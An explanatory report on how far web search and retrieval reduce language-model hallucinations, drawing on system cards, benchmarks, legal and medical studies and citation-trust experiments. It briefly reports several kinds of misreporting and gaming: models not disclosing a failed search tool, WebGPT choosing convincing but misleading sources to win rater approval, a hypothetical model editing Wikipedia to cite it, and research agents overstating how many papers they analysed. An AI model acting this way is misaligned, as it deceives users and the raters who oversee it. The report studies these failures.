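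### OpenAI's tests of its own models

OpenAI reports large improvements on questions more like the ones people ask. On 6 August 2026 it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for that release, compares the models on three sets of prompts. The first comes from ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, the second from conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and the third consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checked the answers for false claims.

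Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets. If GPT-5.5 Instant had made factual errors in 20 of every 100 such answers, Sol would still make them in about eight of every 100.

OpenAI chose these prompts because models are especially likely to hallucinate on them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. The flagged conversations also favour the newer model somewhat, because they were included after an earlier model failed on them. A different model would probably do better there even if it were no more accurate overall. This can't explain the whole improvement, since Sol did about as well on the other two sets.

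A bigger problem for the comparison with retrieval is that OpenAI doesn't state whether the tested models could search the web. It mentions web access only for the model that did the checking. ChatGPT often searches when people use it, and a newer model may search more often or use the results more accurately. The 60% reduction is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's models have improved, but it doesn't show that they answer more reliably from memory.

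OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also doesn't state whether the two models it compares could search. OpenAI again used conversations in which users had flagged errors, and measured whether the new answer contained any factual error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially when it had very little time to reason. OpenAI expects the error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in everyday use.

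One other test in the card does rule out search, because the search tool was unavailable. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a search and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. When both models reasoned for as long as they could, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. An answer can pass this test and still contain errors, but a paralegal who knows that the assistant never opened the rule is much more likely to check it.

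### Errors that remain

Better training can remove many errors that don't come from a missing fact, such as miscounted letters and popular misconceptions. It can also teach a model more specialised facts, as the rise in AA-Omniscience scores suggests. But those facts must be written down where the developer can find them, and the training text will always leave some out.

Abstention works on these very rare facts as long as the model can detect its own uncertainty. It makes the model more reliable by replacing a false answer with no answer, but the paralegal still doesn't know the county court's deadline. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary of their paper that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that a model can avoid hallucinating on them by declining to answer.

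A plain model also can't recall private facts, in this case because public training text doesn't contain them. The federal deadline, for example, runs from the day the defendant received the complaint, and that date is in the law firm's files. A good plain model can explain the rule and prompt for the date, but a person or another system has to look it up.

Facts that changed recently are the hardest case for abstention, because a model abstains when its confidence is low, and it may still have high confidence in an answer that was correct when its training ended. Training it to abstain more often in general would make it withhold many correct answers along with the outdated ones.

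The possible benefit of retrieval depends on how often a model answers falsely and how often it doesn't answer. With GPT-5.5, a search could in principle correct false answers to 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions. With Gemini 4 Carbon, only about 5% of the questions get false answers, and most of the possible benefit lies in answering those it left unanswered. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even models with little knowledge could work well with search if they rarely hallucinate, because they can decline questions they can't answer. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. But this means Haiku answered about 22% of the questions falsely, more than it got right. A system that searched only when Haiku declined to answer would have left all those errors uncorrected.

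## How many errors retrieval removes

Retrieval corrects a false answer from memory only if the search finds the right document and the model reads it properly. It can also add errors, since a poor document may mislead a model that would have been right without it.

### From search to answer

Let s be the probability that the search finds enough evidence to answer a question. Let f be the probability that the model is right when it has that evidence, and m the probability that it is right when it doesn't. Then

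accuracy = s × f + (1 − s) × m

Suppose a system has s = 0.8, f = 0.95 and m = 0.3, and paralegals ask it 100 questions about filing deadlines. The search finds the right rule for 80 questions, and the model answers 76 of those correctly. It also gets 6 of the other 20 right, for a total of 82. This is far better than a plain model that gets 60 right from memory, but slightly worse than one that gets 85.

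If the plain model's accuracy is p, retrieval improves on it only when

s > (p − m) / (f − m)

The search has to succeed more often when the model already answers more questions correctly without it. With the same f and m, it has to succeed on more than 46% of questions to beat the 60% model, and on about 85% to beat the 85% model.

To separate the gains from the losses, let p₁ be the plain model's accuracy on the questions where the search succeeds, and p₀ its accuracy on the rest. Then

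change in accuracy = s(f − p₁) − (1 − s)(p₀ − m)

If the 85% model does equally well on both groups, it gets 8 more answers right with good passages and 11 fewer with poor ones. The whole loss comes from the model doing worse with poor passages than with none. If it ignored poor passages, m would equal p₀ and it would lose nothing. In practice the loss is probably smaller, because a rule that is hard to find by searching is likely to be rare in training text too, which would make p₀ lower than p₁.

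Accuracy also doesn't distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. In the example, the model gets 4 questions wrong despite having the rule, and there are another 14 that it can't answer correctly without the rule. If it declines those 14, the paralegals receive 86 answers, including 4 false deadlines. If it guesses, they receive 100 answers, including 18 false deadlines.

### What lowers each term

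Missed documents lower s, as do relevant documents that lack the needed fact. A history of Rule 12 is relevant to the paralegal's question but may not state the deadline. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* therefore argues that relevance alone is the wrong thing to measure. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether the fetched text contains enough information for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming his country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

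Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, the retrieved text was insufficient 55.4% of the time. They weren't trying to build the best possible search, so a better one might find sufficient text much more often. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made somewhat more of the texts sufficient, but raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

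Questions that need several documents are hard because the search has to find all of them. If a search has an 80% chance of finding each document and the chances are independent, it finds both of two documents 64% of the time and all of four only 41% of the time.

Outdated or mistaken documents lower f. Joren and colleagues define sufficiency in a way that allows a text to be sufficient and wrong, because a system has to judge sufficiency before it knows the true answer. The 2005 practice guide would count as sufficient for the federal deadline, and a model that followed it would give the outdated answer, "20 days".

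Unfaithful reading also lowers f. Joren and colleagues found that models answered a non-trivial share of questions wrongly even when given sufficient text, so better search alone would not remove all the errors. With sufficient text, larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 usually answered well, while smaller ones such as Gemma 2 often gave false answers or abstained.

A more recent system still makes some claims that its retrieved evidence doesn't support. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026), the evidence supported 79–86% of the claims in factual answers on four benchmarks. The other claims were not necessarily false, since the model may have learned them correctly in training. On a fifth benchmark the figure was 67%, which the paper attributes to oversensitive scoring of short numerical answers that differed from the source in their units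 or in the year of the data. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a figure from the wrong year is a mistake for anyone who needs the current one.

Distracting passages lower m. *R³AG* (2026) describes a trivia question for which the model's own knowledge was enough and the retrieved passages did harm. This single case confirms that the loss in the formula above can happen, but doesn't show how often.

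Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 also answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Memory explains only some of this, because the models still answered many questions correctly after the researchers removed the ones they could answer without documents. A passage can supply one missing fact, and the model can remember the rest. When the models didn't answer correctly, they gave false answers more often than they abstained.

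Telling the model to abstain whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would discard the correct answers it gives in those cases. Joren and colleagues instead used a small additional model to determine whether to answer, based on both the sufficiency of the text and the main model's confidence. Among the questions answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%.

### The same model with and without browsing

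When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested its models with and without browsing on prompts that call for long factual answers. LongFact has one set of prompts about concepts and another about objects such as people and places. FActScore has prompts for biographies. The table gives the percentage of factual claims that were wrong, first without browsing and then with it.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
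|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

These figures follow the order of the models in the charts' legends. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* gives the same browsing results for GPT-5 and o3. A *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* confirms both models' results on the objects part of LongFact.

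On biographies, browsing removed about three quarters of the errors made by GPT-5 thinking and o3, and 86% of o4-mini's. The number of errors removed varied much more, from fewer than 3 per 100 claims for GPT-5 thinking to about 18 for o3 and 33 for o4-mini. On general concepts, the models made few errors without browsing, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it.

GPT-5 thinking without browsing also made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three sets, so an OpenAI customer would have reduced errors on these prompts more by switching from o3 to GPT-5 thinking than by paying for o3 to search. But GPT-4o, which is older than o3 and doesn't reason at length before answering, had a lower offline error rate than GPT-5 on LongFact's objects, at 1.1%. These percentages don't measure how much each answer covered, and a model can lower its error rate by making fewer or vaguer claims.

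Search helps far more on short questions chosen to be hard, such as those in SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI. Without browsing, GPT-5 thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, according to a table of published results in Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 95.1% with web search. The two figures may come from separate runs, but that would not explain a difference of 40 points. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so 95% is close to the highest score possible.

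The widely quoted gap between GPT-5's error rates with web access (9.6%) and without it (47%) can't measure the effect of search, because the two figures come from different questions and count errors differently. The 47% is the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5's main model, the version without extended reasoning, got wrong offline. The 9.6% is the share of individual claims that were wrong in the same model's answers to prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, in a test by OpenAI. Those prompts are much easier than SimpleQA, and one false claim out of seven in an answer isn't comparable to a question answered wrongly.

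OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* also states that GPT-5's responses to these everyday prompts were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Both models could search, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors retrieval removes either.

### Two FACTS tests with different questions

Google released the FACTS leaderboard in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% on the Parametric test, which allows no tools, and 77.7% on the Search test, which gives every model the same search engine. It would be the same mistake to conclude that search added 22 points.

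The Parametric test has 2,104 questions that reflect what users look up, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer. The test includes only questions that five open models all got wrong without search.

The Search test has 1,884 questions, most of which require several steps. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The developers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and for some parts they also removed questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. The remaining questions seem harder to answer from memory. If they are, search added more than 22 points to GPT-5's score on them.

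Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores provide a rough check. The final questions included only ones it had failed without search, and it scored 60.0% on them with search. This somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because the model might have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt without it.

An early test of one part of the benchmark used the same questions with and without search and found a much smaller difference. On questions that join two facts, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. A typical question is where Yoko Ono's spouse was born, which requires the model to identify John Lennon first. The high scores on the finished benchmark suggest that later models are much better at searching in steps. They averaged three to five searches per question, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, ran fewer than most.

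Scores also differed less between models on the Search test. Parametric scores ranged from 16% for Grok 4 Fast to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, while Search scores ranged only from 60% to 84%. GPT-5 mini scored 16% on Parametric and 68% on Search. The two tests use different questions, so this is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if search supplies facts that a small model couldn't store.

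Search helps a cautious model like GPT-5 mini mostly by turning abstentions into correct answers. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions on the Parametric test and 23% on the Search test, while its false answers fell from about 16% to about 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about as often on both tests, but its false answers fell from about 55% to 10%, so search mostly replaced false answers with correct ones.

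### Legal and medical work

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading retrieval-based legal products and found that searching legal databases reduced false answers without eliminating them. Those products are now several generations old. Fan and colleagues took most of HalluHard's legal questions from that study and tested newer models on them, so their results are more useful here.

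HalluHard covers law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A model answers a question and then two follow-ups, and is told to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model opens the sources and marks a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, it checks whole answers for things like invented functions. The table gives the percentage of claims marked as hallucinations or, for programming, the percentage of answers.

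| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These hallucination rates include true claims to which the model attached the wrong source, and a plain model has to recall its sources from memory. That is why GPT-5 thinking could average 65% here without search and under 4% on OpenAI's prompts. The benchmark exaggerates how often plain models are wrong and probably how much search helps. The errors that remain with search are more informative, because the model could look at sources and still made claims that they don't support.

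Search helped Opus 4.5 more than GPT-5.2 on research questions, perhaps because the two models used different kinds of documents. Fan and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2 may therefore have found the right paper more often but been unable to read the details it needed.

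In law, GPT-5.2's error rate was two points higher with search. This could easily be chance, because the samples had at most 1,500 claims and the model's error rate without search varied between 26% and 34% depending on how long it reasoned. The three-point rise in Opus 4.5's programming errors could also be chance. Even so, search lowered GPT-5.2's error rate by more than 20 points in research and medicine but brought no improvement in law.

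The legal questions may be the reason. One is about a mechanic on trial for assault. The night before the crime, he told a witness that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the question is whether the witness may testify to this. The hearsay rules are in every textbook, and a capable model has probably memorised them. They are difficult to apply, though, and a search helps little with that. The paralegal's question about a county court's local rule is the opposite case, because the rule is easy to apply once someone has found it.

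Giving a model the right text directly, so that no search is needed, shows how much error remains in its reading and writing. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) did this with essays by OpenAI's o3. An annotator checked every law and precedent the essays mentioned, and found that 34.7% of the mentions were hallucinations when o3 received only the question, 30.8% when the prompt included worked examples, and 22.8% when it also included the text of the law. Adding the text therefore cut the hallucination rate by about a quarter compared with using examples alone.

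Many of the remaining errors probably involved precedents. In the evaluation, 66.9% of mentions of precedents were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of mentions of laws. The text of a statute can help a model correct a misquoted article, but it does little to stop the model from inventing a court decision.

Retrieval removed nearly all of one kind of error in a medical coding task. SNOMED is an international catalogue that gives each clinical concept, such as a disease or procedure, a numerical code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two Claude models on assigning these codes to clinical text. Without retrieval, 11–19% of the codes the models produced didn't exist. With retrieval, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each produced only one nonexistent code.

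Common codes made the plain models look better than they were. When each distinct code is counted only once, between 19% and 53% were invented. This fits the previous section's account of rare facts.

Medical coding is a nearly ideal task for retrieval because the catalogue is complete and official, and a system can copy codes exactly. But the hallucination rate counts only codes that don't exist, so a model could score perfectly while assigning real codes to the wrong conditions. Clinical advice is harder because the model has to interpret a guideline as well as find it. Opus 4.5's 29% rate of unsupported claims on HalluHard's medical questions better indicates the remaining problem, although many of those claims may be true.

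### When the search tool stops working

All these comparisons assume that the search runs. In one test in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, the system used up its quota with a commercial search service and produced no output for 64 of 150 questions about dates and periods. The paper counted these as ties with the rival system and calculated answer quality from the other 86. That is reasonable for judging the method, but a user would have received no answer to those 64 questions.

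In the deadline example, a failure on that scale would reduce the share of correct answers from 82% to 47% if the system returned nothing while the search was down. If the system fell back on a model that answers correctly from memory 60% of the time, the share would be about 73%. Falling back is better for accuracy, but the paralegal has to know when it happens so she can check the deadline.

OpenAI tested whether models disclose that their search tool is broken, and GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later addition to Astra's system card covering the smaller GPT-6 models, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. The improvement extends beyond the most expensive model, but it is much smaller for the cheapest one.

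The ratios don't show how common the problem is, because a fall from 16% to 1% and a fall from 1.6% to 0.1% are both sixteenfold. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage deception, so users of those products probably see fewer failures. Developers who build on the model directly don't get those instructions automatically. It is safer for the software around the model to detect a failed search and tell the user, because that doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

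### Which questions and models gain most

Search removes most errors where a precise fact is rare in training text but easy to find. Examples include clinical codes, SimpleQA's questions and academic references. GPT-5 got references wrong 39% of the time in an offline test that Human Progress quotes. Search removes few errors on questions about general concepts, where current models make few errors, or on legal problems that depend on applying a familiar rule. Questions that combine several facts fall in between, because a plain model is likely to miss one of the facts, but search has more chances to fail.

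The effect of a model's strength is less clear. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found larger gains for small models, and the results on biographies and FACTS suggest the same. But Joren and colleagues found that a stronger model also makes better use of what it reads, so its f is higher as well as its p.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) trained models of different sizes and varied how much text went into training and how much into a searchable collection. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller and less trained models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more in larger and more trained ones. Both can be true because accuracy improves only when the correct option becomes the model's top choice. For example, a passage might raise the correct option's probability from 1% to 20% in a weak model, which may still rank a wrong option higher.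 A rise from 40% to 55% in a strong model can be enough to change its answer.

For current models, the number of errors retrieval removes may depend as much on a model's caution as on its strength. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 22% falsely, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered 59% correctly and 5% falsely. Suppose each model could search and found good evidence for 80% of the questions (s = 0.8), answered 95% of those correctly (f = 0.95) and the rest falsely, and was not harmed by poor passages. Both would then answer almost 90% of all the questions correctly. Fable's false answers would fall from 22% to about 8%, but Carbon's would stay at about 5%, because misreading good evidence would add about as many false answers as the search removed.

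## Whether cited sources let people check the answer

A retrieval-based system still gives some false answers, but it can list the pages it used, which gives readers a chance to spot the mistakes. Defenders of retrieval think sources also matter during training, when developers improve a model partly by having people judge its answers. Those people must be able to recognise an accurate answer to reward it, and sources can help them do so.

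### Judging answers during training

Jacob Hilton, who helped build WebGPT at OpenAI, argues in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an interview by the science writer Chris Patrick, that people can't give a model useful feedback if they can't tell whether its answers are true. He says the model will then go on making the same mistakes, and that people may even reward a falsehood because it sounds convincing, which would train the model to mislead them.

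Cited sources make claims faster to check. A rater might need half an hour to find a county court's local rule, but can compare a claim with the right sentence in a minute. OpenAI gave another reason for making WebGPT cite its sources. Raters' judgments are less noisy when they assess whether a reliable source supports a claim, because that question is less ambiguous than whether the claim is true.

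Nakano and colleagues credit two AI safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, with suggesting the project. Hilton thinks most of its benefit is as practice for supervising more capable systems later.

OpenAI first trained WebGPT to copy people who answered questions with the same browser, then trained it further on human judgments. The questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and the two were about equally accurate. This was a good result for 2021, but it doesn't show how much the citations contributed. Measuring that would require a second model trained on judgments of answers without sources.

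Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* sets the goal of a model that rarely states "negligent falsehoods", claims that are too likely to be false when the model could feasibly have known better. As a provisional target, he suggests that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims should not be negligent falsehoods. He doesn't expect human approval alone to be a good enough training signal, and he reports signs that it was already breaking down with WebGPT.

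OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT warns that checking cited sources could fail, because a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people find convincing even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. OpenAI saw early signs of this in WebGPT's answers. Hilton imagines a more extreme case, in which a "GPT-10" edits a Wikipedia page so that it can cite the page. But a model could mislead a rater without doing that, because the rater sees only the sources it chose. Rewarding well-supported answers therefore works only as long as raters would notice a bad or one-sided source.

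### A quotation for every answer

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that gives a short quotation with each answer, which takes less work to check than a link to a long document. GopherCite passes the question to Google Search and shows the results to Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, one document at a time. Gopher writes many candidate answers, each followed by a quotation, and the software can force the quotation to match the document word for word. A smaller model, trained on about 33,000 human comparisons, then scores the candidates. The system returns the highest-scoring one, or "I don't know" if its score is too low.

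Raters judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, 80% of the answers met both standards. Answers and passages chosen by human annotators met them 83.5% of the time, but 115 questions are too few to tell whether that difference is real. On 121 requests for an explanation, 67% of GopherCite's answers met both standards. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions where its best candidate scored lowest, the share of remaining answers that met both standards rose above 90% for the factual questions and above 80% for the requests for an explanation.

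Much of this success came from the scoring model. If GopherCite had returned its first answer to each factual question, only about 50% of its answers would have met both standards. Reaching 80% took a lot of compute because GopherCite had to generate 64 candidate answers per question. The quotations were valuable here because software used them to reject bad answers.

Menick and colleagues also warn that a supporting quotation doesn't make a claim true. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out misconceptions and fictions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative, barely more than the 21.2% for plain Gopher. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn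 them" and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

These are trick questions, so the gap should be smaller in ordinary use. They still show a bias towards claims that someone has written down. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has little to quote in support of the true answer. DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite*, suggests letting the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true within an advertisement. That wouldn't help the paralegal with a practice guide from 2005, because the guide is meant literally and gives the wrong deadline.

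Negative claims are also hard to support with a citation. Menick and colleagues point out that a system would have to list every president's occupation to support "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The paralegal has the same difficulty if the assistant tells her that no local rule extends her deadline, because no single sentence in any document proves it.

A quotation also doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer. GopherCite writes the answer first and then looks for a quotation to support it:

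p(answer, quotation | question, documents) = p(answer | question, documents) × p(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The system might have answered from memory and added the quotation afterwards. This hardly matters to the paralegal if the quotation is from the current Rule 12 and states the deadline, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the system with the next hundred questions.

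### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, wanted people to be able to inspect the work behind an answer. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contrasts two ways of building a system: training the whole system on whether its final results are good, and dividing the task into steps that people understand and supervising each one. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest. If it wrongly discarded an important trial, a person could find the step where that happened.

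Ought argued that supervising a system's steps, rather than only its final answers, would help with questions such as long-range forecasts, where nobody can wait to see whether the answer was right, and would leave less room for the system to game the measure of success. Ought placed WebGPT between the two approaches because it searched and read in visible steps but learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answer.

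In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought tested the approach on three tasks. Compared with versions that used fewer steps, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on identifying the placebo used in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% on working out how many participants stuck to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on answering questions about research papers. These gains came from models that needed help with long documents, and they don't measure whether people caught more mistakes by looking at the steps.

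Ought doubted that its approach would stay ahead. It conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure, because every component is adjusted to improve the final result. The components eventually lose any clear meaning as a result. Reppert and colleagues predicted that, without better infrastructure for supervising steps, training on outcomes would "eventually crush" the alternative.

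Much of that forecast has come true. Ought's research assistant, Elicit, is now a company, and its founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, discuss the change in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution. Elicit's product now uses models trained largely on outcomes, and the founders can't always see the models' reasoning. Only the structure around the models survives from the original idea. An agent writes a short program in Elicit's own language, such as "screen these papers, then extract the data", and ordinary software runs it. Byun says that document 9,999 therefore goes through the same process as document 5. Stuhlmüller considers it an open question whether checking the process or the output will work better.

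He gives an example of why the process still matters. He and his colleagues asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many they had analysed, the answer was fewer than 100. This is an anecdote from a competitor, and he doesn't give a count of how often it happens. But citations alone wouldn't expose this failure, since a report based on 20 papers can cite all 20 correctly.

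Stuhlmüller wants systems to supply what he calls certificates of reasoning. Citations are one kind, and a record of what the system opened is another. If an answer depends on a paper's methods section and the log shows that the model never opened it, readers have good reason to doubt the answer. A record like this could also support negative claims, such as that no paper refutes a finding. No quoted passage can prove that, but a system with retrieval can show how it searched and why that search would have found a refutation, while a plain model has no search to record.

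People would still have to read those records. Byun says Ought learned from its own tool for displaying them that going through every step in order is an inefficient way to check long work. She prefers separate tests, such as whether the conclusions are consistent with each other and how much they change when an assumption changes.

Elicit advertises sentence-level citations for every claim. It also reports that, on a benchmark it wrote, its agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations in a set of pharmaceutical decisions, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. Covering more considerations does not show that the citations are accurate.

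### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well the citations in an answer do their job:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that need support

Suppose the paralegal gets an answer with five factual sentences and three citations. One citation supports the 21-day deadline, and another supports the sentence on when the period starts. The third links to a page about California that doesn't support the sentence beside it. The last two sentences have no citation. Precision is then two thirds and recall is two fifths. Removing the California link would raise precision to 100% but leave recall unchanged, so a system that cites very little can still score high on precision.

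In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people audit four search engines that write answers. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, reports that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. The other sentences may still have been true, but a reader would have had to confirm that some other way.

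Those products are long out of date, but much newer models still have the problem. On HalluHard's questions about law, research and medicine, about 30–50% of the claims that models made with web search lacked support from a real source. That rate doesn't separate precision from recall, and the questions were hard, so we can't use it to judge whether citations have improved since 2023. But it is high enough that readers shouldn't take a citation as proof that anyone has checked the claim.

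Even a perfect score on both measures would leave some errors. A source may be out of date or apply to another jurisdiction. The TAIRC essay also describes subtler mismatches that a careless checker could accept as support, such as citing a report that a programme exists as evidence that it works, or a study that found a correlation as evidence of a cause. To catch these, a checker needs to know something about the subject and read more than the highlighted sentence.

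### What readers do with citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect readers' trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website that used ChatGPT to answer, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The cited web pages were relevant for some of the people who saw citations, and for the rest were picked at random from pages found for other people's questions.

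Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The citations raised readers' trust without making the answers more accurate. ChatGPT wrote the answers in the same way for every group, and the software looked for relevant pages only after the answer was finished. Readers had some reason for more confidence when the cited pages were relevant, because they could check the answer against them, but random pages gave them no such reason.

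People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%, and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked any. A "check" meant holding the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the page's address, so the share of answers for which someone read the source could be far lower.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The TAIRC essay says these people opened and examined the sources, but the experiment recorded only mouse movement. The experiment also can't establish that checking lowered trust. Ding and colleagues interpret the result as people checking answers they already doubted. An irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

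These were paid volunteers asking whatever came to mind, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A paralegal with a filing deadline has much stronger reasons to check. Still, the 10% figure is a reason not to assume that people will use a citation just because it is there.

### When the check happens

A citation can prevent an error only if someone checks it and the check exposes the error:

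share of errors caught = share of wrong answers checked × chance that a check exposes the error

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant gets 8 of every 100 deadlines wrong, and reading the cited source would expose 80% of those errors. If readers check a random tenth of the answers, they catch fewer than one of the 8 errors on average. If the firm requires a paralegal to read the source for every deadline, she catches about 6. Retrieval uses the same compute and provides the same citations in both cases.

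Citations could even lead people to catch fewer errors. If the paralegal used to look up 15% of uncited answers in the rule book, and always found the error when there was one, she caught 15% of the errors. If citations reassure her so much that she stops doing this and reads the linked source for only 10% of answers, she catches 8%. These numbers are invented, but the experiment by Ding and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this reassuring effect.

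Quoting the source should help by making the check quicker. A quotation takes seconds to read, whereas searching a long linked PDF may take many minutes. A quotation of fifty tokens adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of an answer on Claude Opus 5.5. The main expense is retrieval, which the system may already need to get the answer right.

Software can do the checking when people won't. To check one claim, a model might read a 400-token passage and a 50-token sentence and write a ten-token verdict. On Opus 5.5 this costs

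450 × $0.000004 + 10 × $0.00002 = $0.002

so checking five claims would add one cent to a searched answer that costs 2.6 cents. If the paralegal's time costs $30 an hour, one cent pays for just over a second of it. The system can then remove an unsupported sentence, search again, or send only the doubtful claims to her.

An automatic checker can also miss errors. GopherCite's scoring model received only the quotation, so it couldn't detect when the rest of the document contradicted it. Choosing answers by such a score also favours those it wrongly rates highly. When Menick and colleagues had one version of GopherCite write more candidate answers to each request for an explanation, the highest-scoring answers became less plausible. Automatic checkers are probably best used to filter out obvious mismatches between a sentence and its source, leaving a person to judge whether the source is current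 and applies to the case.

Sources can also help diagnose errors. If the firm misses a deadline, a record of the query and the retrieved passages will show whether the search missed the rule or the model misread it. The system has to keep the passages exactly as the model received them, because a linked page may change later.

When neither a person nor software will check the answer to a casual question, the citation adds nothing, so retrieval is worth its extra compute only if it makes the answer more accurate.

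## Whether retrieval makes a system safer or easier to attack

Checking citations can catch false answers, but not true ones that help someone commit a crime. Most tests have found that systems answering from vetted documents are more likely than plain generative models to give such help, even though vetting might be expected to reduce the harmful material they draw on. Retrieval also gives outsiders a way to reach the model, and a system connected to the live web may be able to take actions there as well as read.

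### Harmful requests

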